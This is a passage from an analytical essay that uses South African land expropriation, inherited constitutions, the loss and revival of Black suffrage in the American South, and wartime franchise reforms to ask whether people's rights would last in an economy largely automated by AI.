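The ANC then turned to ordinary legislation, and President Cyril Ramaphosa signed the Expropriation Act in January 2025. The act lists circumstances in which it may be just and equitable to pay nothing for expropriated land, such as when the owner has abandoned it. More than a year later, he had not brought the act into force, according to Moonstone's *SCA's property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*.

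The Western Cape High Court heard three challenges to the Expropriation Act together in August 2026 (Legal Resources Centre, *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*, 2026). One group of opponents argued that the constitution requires the state to pay something, that nobody can "pay an amount of nothing", and that parliament had used an ordinary law to get around the failure of the constitutional amendment. The president's lawyers replied that the constitutional standard had not changed, that paying nothing would be just only in exceptional cases, and that courts would have the final say (Sunday Times, *Presidency defends 'just and equitable' standard in Expropriation Act*, 2026). The Democratic Alliance also argued that too few provinces had validly voted for the bill (SABC News, *DA challenges legality of Expropriation Act in W Cape High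 Court*). The court had apparently not ruled by early October.

Courts still enforce the limits on expropriation in other cases. In May 2026 the appeal court blocked the city of Tshwane from expropriating land to avoid carrying out an eviction order, according to Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* (2026). But if the High Court upholds the act, a simple majority will have achieved part of what parliament could not do by amending the property clause. A guaranteed public share of AI profits could shrink in the same way if judges accepted a broad definition of "exceptional".

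### How often new democracies replace inherited constitutions

Chile and South Africa are famous partly because their protections lasted, so they may give too favourable an impression. Albertus and Menaldo, in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), studied 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy began with a constitution that a dictatorship had drafted and adopted. The share depends on how one defines a transition. Fearon and Francois, in *Elite-Initiated Democratization*, applied the same classification of constitutions to a different list of transitions and counted 37 such cases out of 77 (48%) between 1946 and 2004.

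The new democracies amended or replaced 50 of the 80 constitutions. Another eight democracies returned to dictatorship before changing theirs, and the other 22 constitutions remained unamended in 2006. Because the 50 include minor amendments, they overstate how often the old elite lost something important. Replacement is a clearer sign of such a loss. It happened in 26 cases, 21 of them within five years of the transition, according to the dates Albertus and Menaldo list. An inherited constitution that survived the first few years of democracy therefore had a fairly good chance of lasting.

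Albertus and Menaldo estimate that a former dictator's death raised the rate of constitutional amendment or replacement by 156%. They argue that outgoing rulers design many protections to cover their own lifetimes, and that their successors have less at stake and find it harder to act together. A severe economic slowdown also made change more likely, but only if the dictator was already dead. Chile only partly fits this pattern, since it abolished the appointed senators a year before Pinochet died.

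Inherited constitutions also seem to have benefited the people who wrote them. Democracies with such constitutions had lower total government spending than other democracies, by 1.8% of GDP, and lower social spending, by 0.5%. They collected 0.6% of GDP less in taxes on income, profits and capital gains, and they were 25% less likely to exile, imprison or kill the last dictator.

The policy estimates account for lasting differences between countries and still hold after controlling for the type of dictatorship. But they can't show that the constitutions themselves caused the policy differences, because an elite strong enough to impose a constitution may also be strong enough to resist taxes in other ways. The measure is also broad enough to include Romania's communist constitution, which Nicolae Ceaușescu never intended as protection against elected successors and which Romanians replaced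 within two years of his execution. South Africa, the book's opening example, is not among the 122 transitions, probably because the definition of democracy requires power to pass from one party to another.

### What the old rulers kept besides the text

Some scholars doubt that such bargains can be enforced. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) cite Barbara Geddes, who argued that agreements made during a transition explain little because nobody can enforce them afterwards. They also cite James Fearon's argument that a minority expecting to lose power may do better to fight now than to trust a constitution. The Chilean and South African cases suggest these doubts are too pessimistic, at least for groups that keep some power of their own.

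Albertus and Menaldo give several reasons why a new democracy might leave an inherited constitution alone. Its opponents may disagree about what should replace it, and a government that ignores one part of it may weaken its own authority to enforce the rest. Both reasons would apply to protections for the public, at least while the government still needed people to obey the law willingly. But the old elites could also pay for political parties and newspapers, and the army could threaten a coup if a government broke the bargain.

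The protections that Myanmar's generals wrote for themselves depended heavily on force. Their 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the military, along with control of the defence, home affairs and border ministries. The National League for Democracy won the 2015 election and could pass laws, but Fearon and Francois point out that it could not implement them in the areas the military controlled. The generals didn't have to trust the new government to respect their position, because they commanded the soldiers and police. After the League won again in 2020, the generals used the soldiers to overthrow it.

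White South Africans gave up control of the army but kept most of their land, companies and professional skills. The Daily Maverick notes that they still hold most of the arable land, and attributes much of this to the constitution. But the ANC had other reasons to be cautious, since seizing farms and companies would have frightened off investors, reduced tax revenue and harmed its own supporters who had begun to acquire property. White voters also helped elect the parties that opposed the 2021 amendment.

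The parallel with departing rulers may fail for ordinary people in a largely automated economy. Chile's generals and South Africa's landowners could still harm a government that broke its promises, while ordinary people would have neither armed force nor scarce skills. Many would still own homes and have pensions, but a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies could take these without losing much income.

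Unlike those groups, the public would have the advantage of being a majority. Chile's right needed appointed senators and a favourable electoral system because it expected to lose fair elections. The public would only need elections to remain fair and the winners to have real power over AI. But it would be relying on its votes to keep elections fair, while the army could defend its privileges without votes.

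South Africa's apartheid-era civil servants may be a better comparison than its landowners. The new government needed their work at first and gradually learned to do without it, much as AI might reduce employers' need for workers. The civil servants lost their influence but kept their pensions, which came from a fund with its own assets. The outgoing government had put a lot of extra money into that fund in its final years.

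## Black suffrage in the American South after federal enforcement ended

Black men across the American South gained the vote in 1867 under the protection of the US Army. Southern states took it from nearly all of them between 1890 and 1910, after the federal government had stopped defending it. The constitutional amendment that guaranteed the right stayed in force, and southern landowners still needed Black workers, but neither was enough to protect the vote.

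### Land granted and taken back

Land was the first protection that freed slaves lost. In January 1865, near the end of the Civil War, General William T. Sherman set aside a strip of coast from South Carolina to northern Florida for Black families, in plots of up to 40 acres. The families received only a "possessory" title, which let them occupy the land until Congress decided who owned it. About 40,000 people had settled there by June.

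Andrew Johnson, who became president after Lincoln's assassination in April, soon began pardoning former Confederates and returning their property. Oliver Howard ran the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped former slaves, and tried to exempt land that Black families were already farming. Johnson overruled him in September. Over the following months, soldiers made most families sign labour contracts with the returning owners or leave.

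Sherman had made the grant by military order, so a president could cancel it without asking Congress. Losing the land also weakened the vote when it came, because most freedpeople had to work on somebody else's land. *Was Freedom Road a Dead End?*, by Frieden, Grossman and Lowery (2025), describes cotton landowners who controlled their labourers so tightly that they could count on huge local majorities for the Democrats, then the party of white supremacy.

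### How the army made the vote effective

In March 1867 Congress overrode Johnson's veto and put ten former Confederate states under military command. To regain self-government, each had to write a new constitution that let Black men vote. More than 700,000 Black men registered. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal and historical organisation, 258 of the 1,027 delegates who wrote the new constitutions were Black.

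The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, barred the states and the federal government from denying anyone the vote because of race, and gave Congress the power to enforce this by law. Congress used that power to pass the Enforcement Acts of 1870 and 1871, which made it a federal crime to intimidate voters, provided for federal supervision of elections, and let the president send troops against the Ku Klux Klan. Frieden and colleagues judge that federal enforcement had suppressed the Klan by 1872.

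Black southerners voted in large numbers during Reconstruction, which ended in 1877, and well over a thousand held office. In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Naidu (2012) reports that 74 of South Carolina's 128 legislators were Black in 1868. As late as 1876, about three-quarters of eligible Black men voted in South Carolina and Louisiana.

*Sustaining Democracy with Force* (Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso 2021) examines how much of this depended on soldiers. It matches the locations of army garrisons between 1868 and 1878 with the home counties of more than a thousand Black convention delegates and state legislators. Simply comparing counties that had garrisons with those that did not could mislead, because the army might have chosen places where Black candidates would have won anyway. But most garrisons closed because Congress kept shrinking the occupation, so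 the paper could compare the same counties with and without troops. The number of posts fell from roughly 200 in 1871 to 70 in 1876, according to Jensen's summary of the paper for the blog Broadstreet. The paper found that nearby troops made the election of Black legislators more likely, and that the effect was stronger where the Freedmen's Bureau also had an office.

Troops also affected policy. In an earlier paper, *De Facto Power, Democracy, and Taxation*, Chacón and Jensen (2018) compared occupied and unoccupied counties. Occupied counties with large Black populations levied higher taxes, which paid for schools among other things, and their taxes fell further after the troops left. Using Acemoglu and Robinson's landowner model, Chacón and Jensen interpret this to mean that soldiers stopped the old elite from using its de facto power to cancel the new voters' de jure power.

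### Violence, fraud and the end of military protection

Events in Mississippi show how much federal troops could matter. In December 1874, armed white men in Vicksburg forced the county's elected Black sheriff, Peter Crosby, to resign, and killed dozens of Black people who came to support him. Federal troops arrived the next month and put Crosby back in office. Before the state election later in 1875, the Republican governor asked for troops again, but the Grant administration did not send them. Democrats won by terrorising Black voters, and in Yazoo County, where most people were Black, Republicans received seven votes.

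The Supreme Court made prosecution harder in 1876 when, in *United States v. Cruikshank*, it threw out the convictions of men who had taken part in a massacre of Black people at Colfax, Louisiana. The Court reasoned in part that the Fourteenth Amendment restrained states, not private individuals. Rutherford Hayes took office after that year's disputed presidential election and ordered the last soldiers guarding Republican state governments back to their barracks.

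Black southerners continued to vote. Naidu cites research showing that federal prosecutions for violating the Fifteenth Amendment continued into the 1890s, and that southern Democrats worried about them. Eleven Black southerners sat in Congress between 1877 and 1901. Republicans and independents still won between a third and a half of the vote in elections for governor during the 1880s. Democrats could usually win by fraud and violence, but they had to use both again at every election, and they always faced the risk that poor white farmers would join Black voters against them.

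### The failed elections bill and the new state constitutions

In 1890 Republicans tried to strengthen federal protection with Henry Cabot Lodge's elections bill. It would have let local voters request federal supervisors for elections to the House of Representatives and given federal officials a role in certifying the results. The House passed it by 155 votes to 149. Republican senators then set it aside to pass a tariff, and Democrats delayed it with long speeches when it returned. In January 1891, several western Republicans who wanted the government to coin more silver joined the Democrats, and the Senate dropped the bill by a single vote.

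Mississippi had written a new constitution while the bill was pending. The state couldn't openly exclude Black men, so it required voters to pay a poll tax and to read or interpret a section of the constitution to a registrar's satisfaction. Other southern states followed with similar rules. Naidu notes that the poll tax was never more than $2, but a sharecropper with little cash might have to pay it six to nine months before an election. In some states he also owed it for every earlier year. Democrats won control of Congress and the presidency in 1892, and in 1894 they repealed most of the Enforcement Acts' election provisions.

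The Supreme Court then declined to intervene in *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898). Henry Williams, a Black man indicted for murder by an all-white jury, argued that Mississippi had designed its voting rules to keep Black men off the voter rolls and therefore off juries. The Court unanimously rejected his claim because the rules did not mention race and he had shown only that officials could abuse them, not that they had.

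Jackson Giles seemed to have the evidence that Williams lacked. He had voted in Montgomery, Alabama, for about thirty years before registrars refused him under the state's 1901 constitution, and he sued on behalf of more than 5,000 other Black men. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the whole registration system was a fraud, as Giles claimed, the Court could not help by adding another name to the rolls. He also doubted that a court order would work if most white Alabamians were determined to stop Black people from voting, and said Giles would have to seek help from the state or Congress.

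Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896. It adopted a new constitution in 1898, and the number fell to 5,320 by 1900 and 1,342 by 1904.

### What the laws added to the violence

Scholars disagree about how much these laws mattered. The political scientist V.O. Key argued in 1949 that violence and economic pressure had already driven most Black voters out of politics, and that the laws mainly confirmed the result. The historian J. Morgan Kousser later used election data to argue that the laws themselves greatly reduced voting. If Key was right, the Fifteenth Amendment had been nearly worthless since the 1870s, whereas Kousser's findings would mean it had preserved some Black voting that the elite still needed to suppress.

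Naidu tested this by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders between 1870 and 1920. These counties usually had similar soil, labour markets and racial attitudes, but their states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests in different years. Each law reduced turnout by 8% to 22%, with the largest falls in elections for governor. Turnout in the paired counties had not been diverging beforehand, which supports Kousser's view that the laws themselves reduced turnout.

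The laws also damaged Black schools. Naidu estimates that each law cut the number of teachers per Black child by 10% to 23%, with no significant effect on teachers per white child. The estimate is smaller and not quite statistically significant when he accounts for the secret ballot, which made voting harder for people who couldn't read. Farm values per acre rose by about 3.5% even though the Black population fell by 4%. Using a model of land and labour markets, he calculates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income while landowners gained 12%. The effect on land values is about half as large and no longer statistically significant when he uses all southern counties, so the landowners' gain is less certain than the fall in turnout.

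Some of the gains Black Southerners made while they could vote lasted after they lost the vote. Frieden and colleagues found that counties that once had more federal troops and Freedmen's Bureau offices still had more Black farm owners and homeowners, and fewer sharecroppers, in the early twentieth century. They suggest that Black voters had raised local taxes to pay for schools, and people kept the education they had received. The effects were weaker in cotton counties, where planters were strongest. The army and the Bureau did not choose their locations at random, so some of the difference may have existed before they arrived. But the finding suggests that people with temporary political power should use some of it to gain things they would keep if they lost that power.

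### Why the need for Black labour did not protect the vote

Landowners couldn't grow cotton or sugar without Black workers, but the workers could use this leverage only if they could refuse to work and survive the consequences. Sugar workers were in the best position, because cane spoils if it isn't cut and processed in time. In November 1887, about 10,000 sugar workers in Louisiana, most of them Black, went on strike during the harvest. The state sent in the militia. White vigilantes in the town of Thibodaux then killed at least thirty Black people, by most estimates, and the strike collapsed.

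Landowners' need for labour also gave them a reason to attack Black suffrage. Black voters could vote to tax land to pay for schools, and elect sheriffs who would not help employers stop workers from leaving. Once Black men lost the vote, landowners found it easier to pass laws that restricted workers' movement and to rent convicts from the state.

Black workers kept some bargaining power because they could leave. In 1910 J.W. Joyner, North Carolina's school superintendent, warned that further cuts to Black education would drive the best Black workers out of the state. Naidu cites research by the economist Robert Margo which found that the fear of losing workers led southern districts to provide some schooling for Black families. The schools were poor, and the families' value as workers did not get them the vote.

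Black southerners' political rights may have depended more on the Republican Party's need for their votes than on planters' need for their labor. In the 1870s the party relied on Black voters to win southern seats and hold the presidency. By 1896 William McKinley could win without a single former Confederate state, so Black southern voters were no longer as useful to the party, although planters still needed Black workers. Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress from 1897 to 1911 but never restored the election laws that Democrats had repealed.

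This history therefore can't show how rulers would treat people whose work they no longer needed. It is better evidence of what can happen when people lose the enforcer of their rights. It counts against any plan that assumes being needed is enough to protect people's rights, and against any plan that leaves enforcement to a party, a regulator or, as with some treaties, a foreign government, because the enforcer's interests may change.

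### A right revived after sixty years

The southern states had worked around the Fifteenth Amendment without repealing it, so anyone with the power to enforce it could still do so. The Supreme Court relied on it in 1915 to strike down "grandfather clauses", which excused most white men from literacy tests, and again in 1944 to forbid whites-only primary elections. But few Black southerners could vote until Congress acted. In 1964, only 16 of about 29,000 elected officials in the former Confederacy were Black, according to The American Prospect (2001).

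The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended literacy tests in most of the South and let federal officials register voters. Section 2 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide. Section 5 introduced "preclearance", which required places with a record of discrimination to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before changing any voting rule. Registrars could no longer invent a new obstacle each time a court removed an old one, because the burden of going to court had moved from voters to governments. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black people registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to about 60% in 1967.

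The Fifteenth Amendment made it much easier to protect Black voting rights through the Voting Rights Act of 1965. South Carolina challenged the Act, and in 1966 the Supreme Court upheld it as a proper use of Congress's power to enforce the amendment. Without the amendment, supporters might have needed to pass a new one, which thirteen states could have blocked, and the former Confederacy alone had eleven.

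Black southerners helped revive the amendment by organising boycotts, marches and registration drives at great personal risk. Black veterans of the world wars were among those who demanded the vote. Millions of other Black people had moved to northern and western cities, where they could vote and politicians wanted their support. Southern landowners also had less reason to resist. Machines picked less than a tenth of US cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970, so planters had little to gain from keeping field workers powerless.

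Black southerners lost the vote when landowners needed their labour most and recovered it as that need disappeared. This fits poorly with a simple theory that people's political power depends on how much their labour is needed. They could still put pressure on others by boycotting buses and shops, filling jails and influencing elections elsewhere. A right that went unused during the transition to AI could be revived in the same way only if somebody later had both the power and a reason to enforce it.

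A dormant right is also worth little to the people who lose it. Most of the men whom Louisiana removed from its rolls died before they could register again. In the earlier franchise example, a secure vote was worth 100 to people who valued each period at 90% of the previous one. If periods are years and the benefits start only after 65 years, roughly the wait from 1900 to 1965, the vote is worth about 0.1. People who cared much more about their descendants, and valued each year at 98% of the previous one, would still lose 73% of the vote's value by waiting.

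### *Shelby County* and *Callais*

The revived protection again depended on federal institutions, which could withdraw it. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress could no longer use the Act's formula for deciding which places needed preclearance, because it relied on decades-old data. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed to large increases in Black registration and turnout. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in dissent that dropping preclearance because it had worked was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. The Court left the preclearance requirement, Section 5, in the law, but without a formula it applied almost nowhere. Within hours, Texas announced that it would enforce a voter ID law that preclearance had blocked.

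Opponents of a new voting rule then had to rely mainly on Section 2, which let them sue after a state had adopted the rule. Congress had amended Section 2 in 1982 to cover rules with discriminatory results, regardless of intent. The Court made such suits harder to win in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), and harder still in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about electoral district boundaries.

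About 30% of Louisiana's people are Black, but its 2022 map gave Black voters a majority in only one of six congressional districts. After a federal judge found that the map probably violated Section 2, legislators drew a second majority-Black district. A group describing themselves as "non-African-American voters" then challenged the new map, and on 29 April 2026 the Court agreed with them 6–3. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion held that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander, because Section 2 had never required the second district and Louisiana therefore had no sufficient reason to use race in drawing it.

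The Court left Section 2 in place but changed what challengers must prove. A state is now liable only if the evidence supports a "strong inference" that it intentionally drew districts to give minority voters less opportunity because of their race, as CBS News reports in *Supreme Court weakens Voting Rights Act in major redistricting case*. The Advocate's *Samuel Alito justified a Supreme Court ruling that threatens majority-Black voting districts* explains that challengers must also offer an alternative map that meets all the state's legitimate political goals, including partisan ones, and show that party loyalty doesn't explain why Black and white people vote differently. Showing this is very difficult where most Black voters are Democrats and most white voters are Republicans.

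Alito argued that the new standard follows from the Act's wording and fits the limited power the Fifteenth Amendment gives Congress. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that the ruling left Section 2 "all but a dead letter". Pamela Karlan, a law professor, argues in Just Security that the Court reduced the section to restating the Constitution's ban on deliberate discrimination, although Congress had rewritten it in 1982 to go further. If Alito's view of the amendment prevails, a future Congress might not be able to restore the results test by ordinary law.

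Soon after *Callais*, Louisiana's governor suspended the state's House primaries so that legislators could draw a new map. In Mississippi, the ruling undid a victory by Black voters in a case over the state's supreme court districts, which was supposed to lead to special elections. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) describes that reversal. The New Republic's *Trump and the Supreme Court Are Crushing Black Power* discusses the elimination of a Memphis-area congressional district.

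Black southerners can still register and vote in numbers that would have been impossible in 1904, and *Callais* concerns the combined weight of their votes rather than their ability to cast them. The loss of representation may also be smaller than critics fear. *To Win Their Races, Black Politicians Confront a New Landscape* notes that about half of the more than 60 Black members of Congress already represent districts without a Black majority. The November 2026 elections will be the first national test under the new standard, though many states had begun their primaries before the ruling and had little time to redraw their maps.

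## Voting rights won in mass-mobilization wars

Governments needed more ordinary people as soldiers in the two world wars than ever before or since, and many countries extended the vote during or soon after those wars. Most of these countries later gave up mass conscript armies, so their history offers some evidence about what happens to political rights when rulers stop needing mass military service, one of the things people gave in exchange for those rights.

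### How a mass army can lead to the vote

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies tend to become more equal as their "military participation ratio", the share of the population that a state uses for military purposes, rises. In the First World War, Britain mobilised about 13% of its people, and France and Germany about 20%.

Andreski's ratio measures how much rulers need soldiers but doesn't explain why they would offer soldiers the vote instead of money. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) presents a model that explains this choice. Officers can send conscripts to the front but can't fully observe how hard they fight, so the conscripts need a reason to fight hard. The elite can promise them payments or the vote. If it breaks its promise, soldiers won't fight in the next war, and the country will lose. This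 threat is strongest just after a war, when the model assumes another is fairly likely, and weakens as peace continues.

For example, suppose the elite earns 10 a period, and 10 in the next period is worth 9 today. The chance of war in the next period is 50% just after a war and 2% once peace has settled. The vote would cost the elite 2 a period, or 20 in total. Payments of 1.2 a period, or 12 in total, would also make soldiers fight, if they believed the payments would continue. Soldiers can believe a promise only if breaking it would cost the elite more than keeping it. These illustrative numbers give three outcomes:

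| Share of income lost permanently in a defeat | Cost of breaking a promise just after a war | Cost of breaking a promise in settled peace | What the elite offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.7 | 5.5 | Nothing |
| 50% | 23.3 | 6.9 | The vote |
| 90% | 42.0 | 12.4 | Payments |

In the model, when defeat would cost 50%, the elite would stop the payments once peace was established. It would still grant the vote straight after the war, and democracy is permanent once granted. When defeat would cost 90%, the elite fears defeat enough to keep paying, so it doesn't have to give up power.

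Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, which had no natural borders, gave its people social reforms while Britain and the United States gave them the vote. Germany fits this explanation awkwardly, because all German men could vote for the national parliament from 1871. Ticchi and Vindigni reply that Prussia's elite kept control through the upper chamber and a Prussian voting system weighted by wealth. In 1916 and again in 1917, the Kaiser promised to reform that system. But another study of conscription counts the 1871 reform as support for the theory that soldiers win the vote, so the German case is weak evidence for either account.

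The model gives less reason for optimism once armies no longer need many people. If rulers expected AI-controlled weapons to fight the next war, soldiers could not punish them for breaking a promise, and the elite would lose nothing by breaking it, even if the last war had just ended.

### Britain's reform of 1918

Britain introduced conscription in 1916, when roughly four in ten men could not vote. Residence rules would also have excluded many voters who were away fighting. The Representation of the People Act of 1918 gave the vote to men from age 21, servicemen from age 19, and women over 30 who met a property qualification. The electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million, or three-quarters of adults, according to Ticchi and Vindigni. Parliament also took the vote away from many conscientious objectors for five years, which suggests its members saw voting as something men earned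 by serving.

The war was only one cause. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, note that the process arguably began with a franchise bill in 1912, before Britain had entered the war or introduced conscription. The rules for women also don't look like a reward for service, because the age limit excluded most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories. Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, attributes such limits to party competition. Conservative parties that could not avoid reform agreed to it on terms that favoured their older, wealthier likely supporters. British women got the vote on the same terms as men in 1928, after ten years of peace. French women had also kept farms and factories running during the war, but the Senate rejected votes for women in 1922, and they did not get the vote until 1944.

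### What comparisons between countries find

In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether conscription makes countries more likely to extend the vote to more men. They excluded countries where all men could already vote, which left 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions, from Portugal in 1834 to Brazil in 1985. Without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime. At the wartime rate, the chance of an extension during a four-year war is about 40%, so even with conscription, most wars of that length would bring no new voting rights.

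They also tested two explanations for this. If governments gave men the vote in return for risking their lives, conscription should have had no effect on reforms that gave only women the vote, and they found no effect. If governments were afraid of armed men coming home, conscription should have led to wider democratic reforms just after wars, but they found no evidence that it did. Both results favour the first explanation. However, the wartime figure rests on only some of the 47 extensions, so a few unusual cases could change it substantially.

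Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used data from around the world and reached a different conclusion, that the size of a country's armed forces "never matters" for extensions of the vote. He also checked whether the forces grew in the following year, because Ticchi and Vindigni's theory implies that reform should come before mobilisation, and found that this didn't matter either. In his account, the poorer classes fought their way into politics, and the parties they supported then treated votes for women as a way to beat their rivals. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Ingesson and colleagues also found little effect in peacetime, and a comparison based on army size could miss an effect that appears only when conscripts are fighting. Przeworski did find that governments were much more likely to lower the voting age after wars.

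Fear of revolution may explain some of the extensions of the vote around wars. Aidt and Jensen studied Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions in other countries to measure how threatened each elite felt. One more revolutionary event raised the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries by about two percentage points and the odds of a suffrage reform by 75%. They found some evidence that war mattered too. Ticchi and Vindigni's list of extensions around the First World War includes Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which were all neutral. The Dutch and Swedish governments had no soldiers to reward for fighting, and their reforms followed the Russian Revolution of 1917.

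War explains women's suffrage even less fully. Teele calculates that in 44% of countries women won the vote gradually, after some men already had it, and in another 28% a colonial or occupying power imposed it. She argues that reform in the gradual cases needed both a strong women's movement and politicians in close contests who expected women to vote for them. In 32 countries she examined, leaders of the left, centre and right were about equally likely to be in power when women got the vote.

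A mass war is also not necessary for democracy. Most Latin American dictatorships gave way to elected governments in the 1980s and early 1990s without one, although Ticchi and Vindigni link the weakness of democracy in the region to its lack of such wars in the twentieth century.

### Conscription and taxes on the rich

Soldiers may also demand money from people who stayed at home and profited from the war. Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, argue that mass mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the rich as their fair share of the burden, since the state had conscripted the labour of the poor. The top rate of US federal income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918, and reached 94% in 1944.

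In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage compared how inheritance taxes changed over two centuries in countries that did and did not mobilise for mass war, and in countries that did and did not widen the vote. They found very strong evidence that mobilisation raised these taxes and little evidence that a wider vote did. The vote may therefore have done less for the poor, at least through taxes on the rich, than the franchise model assumes, which matters for anyone who hopes to use the vote to secure a share of wealth.

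Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes research by the economist Juliana Londoño Vélez, which found that wars in which more than 2% of the population served made income taxes substantially more progressive, and that the effect lasted after the fighting stopped. But Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, found in data from up to 18 countries that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

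Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of demands for fairness from that of the need to repay war debts, which in some cases exceeded 150% of GDP. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, therefore compared places within Britain, which all shared the same national debt. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British soldiers killed in the First World War and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. Between 1918 and 1935, each additional percentage point in the death rate was associated with a vote share for left-wing parties that was 0.47 percentage points higher. Across 424 votes on tax legislation, Members of Parliament from places with heavy losses were also more likely to support progressive taxes. This link was strongest among Conservatives, who usually opposed such taxes.

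The electoral effect was modest. Tchaouchev calculates that a death rate about three percentage points higher everywhere would have given the left another 91 seats, or fewer than 3% of the roughly 3,500 contests over seven general elections. Places that lost more men may have differed in other ways, and he accepts that debt probably pushed taxes up as well.

### Soldiers who lost the vote or never received it

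Italy tied voting closely to military service. A 1912 law gave the vote to nearly all men over 30, and to men between 21 and 30 only if they could read, had a certain income or had served in the armed forces. After the First World War, Parliament extended it to all men over 21 and to younger men who had served at the front. Benito Mussolini became prime minister in 1922 and banned opposition parties in 1926. By 1928, about ten years after the postwar reform, the vote was worthless because voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates.

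Mussolini kept conscription and sent large armies to Ethiopia, Spain and the Second World War, but his need for soldiers did not protect their vote, just as planters' need for Black workers had not protected Black suffrage in the American South. Veterans did not act as one group, and many joined the fascist squads that attacked socialists and trade unions. Tchaouchev cites a study by Acemoglu and colleagues which found that Italian towns that lost more men gave more support to the socialists, and that fear of the socialists then helped the fascists. In Germany, according to other research that Tchaouchev cites, areas with heavier losses gave more support to the extreme right. People who have suffered in a war may use their political power to support a party that will abolish elections.

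Colonial soldiers usually received much less than soldiers from the ruling country. In the First World War, France recruited well over 150,000 West African soldiers, known as the Tirailleurs Sénégalais. Blaise Diagne, who represented Senegal in the French parliament, obtained laws in 1915 and 1916 that confirmed the citizenship of people from four coastal towns in return for military service. Those towns already elected a deputy who could bargain for them. Most of the soldiers came from elsewhere and remained colonial subjects. France gave them citizenship in 1946, after a second world war, and universal suffrage only in 1956.

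About 180,000 Black soldiers served in the Union army during the American Civil War. Ticchi and Vindigni note that Republicans used this service to argue for the Fifteenth Amendment. Another 380,000 Black Americans served in the First World War, by which time southern states had taken the vote from nearly all their Black citizens. The states did not restore it after the war. During that war, the army put most Black soldiers in labour and supply units, so it had less reason to worry about how hard they would fight.

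More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War. When the Supreme Court forbade whites-only primaries in 1944, the *New York Times* reporter Arthur Krock attributed the decision to the common sacrifices of wartime. Yet most Black southerners still could not vote until the Voting Rights Act, twenty years after the war ended. Native American veterans could claim citizenship from 1919, but according to the Scholars Strategy Network's summary of work by the historian Alexander Keyssar, many Native Americans could not vote until the 1950s.

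Rousseau's *War and Rights* includes both the Tirailleurs and Black American soldiers among its cases. He finds that war reduces rights at first, but that rights expand as a war becomes longer and larger. For minorities and colonial subjects, that expansion could take most of a lifetime. Their governments needed their service but answered mainly to voters from other groups, and could use other troops against them if they rebelled.

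### After the mass army

Technology helped to create mass armies and later made them less useful. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) attributes both changes mainly to transport and communications. Railways let states move and supply huge numbers of men, so armies grew in the nineteenth century. In the late twentieth century, precise long-range weapons made large concentrations of troops less attractive. Autonomous weapons could continue this trend.

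Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960, the United States ended the draft in 1973, and France, Spain, Italy and Germany stopped conscripting between 2001 and 2011. None of these countries took the vote away from the people they no longer conscripted. This is good evidence that a right can outlast the particular need that helped produce it. By then, women and people too old to fight could also vote, and every party relied on voters who had never been soldiers.

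But when these governments ended conscription, their citizens lost only one kind of leverage over them. They still did nearly all the work and paid most of the taxes. In early 1974, more than a decade after the last British conscript went home, a dispute with the coal miners forced much of British industry onto a three-day week, and the government lost the election it called over the issue. Professional armies still need human volunteers, too. The survival of the vote therefore can't show whether rights would last if rulers needed neither soldiers nor workers.

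Taxes on the rich were less durable than the vote. The top US rate fell from 91% in 1963 to 28% in 1988, and is now 37%. In Britain, the top rate on earnings fell from 83% in 1978 to 40% in 1988. According to EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's 2016 book, supporters of progressive taxes ended up on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded. The book also argues, according to a summary by the campaign group Canadians for Tax Fairness, that appeals to unequal sacrifice no longer persuade people when wars involve so few of them.

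The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The United States cut its top rate from 91% to 70% in 1964 and 1965, while it was still drafting men, and Britain kept very high rates for almost twenty years after its last call-up. Governments also worried that wealthy people and companies would move abroad, and many economists came to believe that very high rates discouraged work and investment. Even as top rates fell, voters kept their pensions and health care, which most of them used. Public social spending in the average OECD country rose from about 15% of GDP in 1980 to about 21% in recent years, partly because populations aged.

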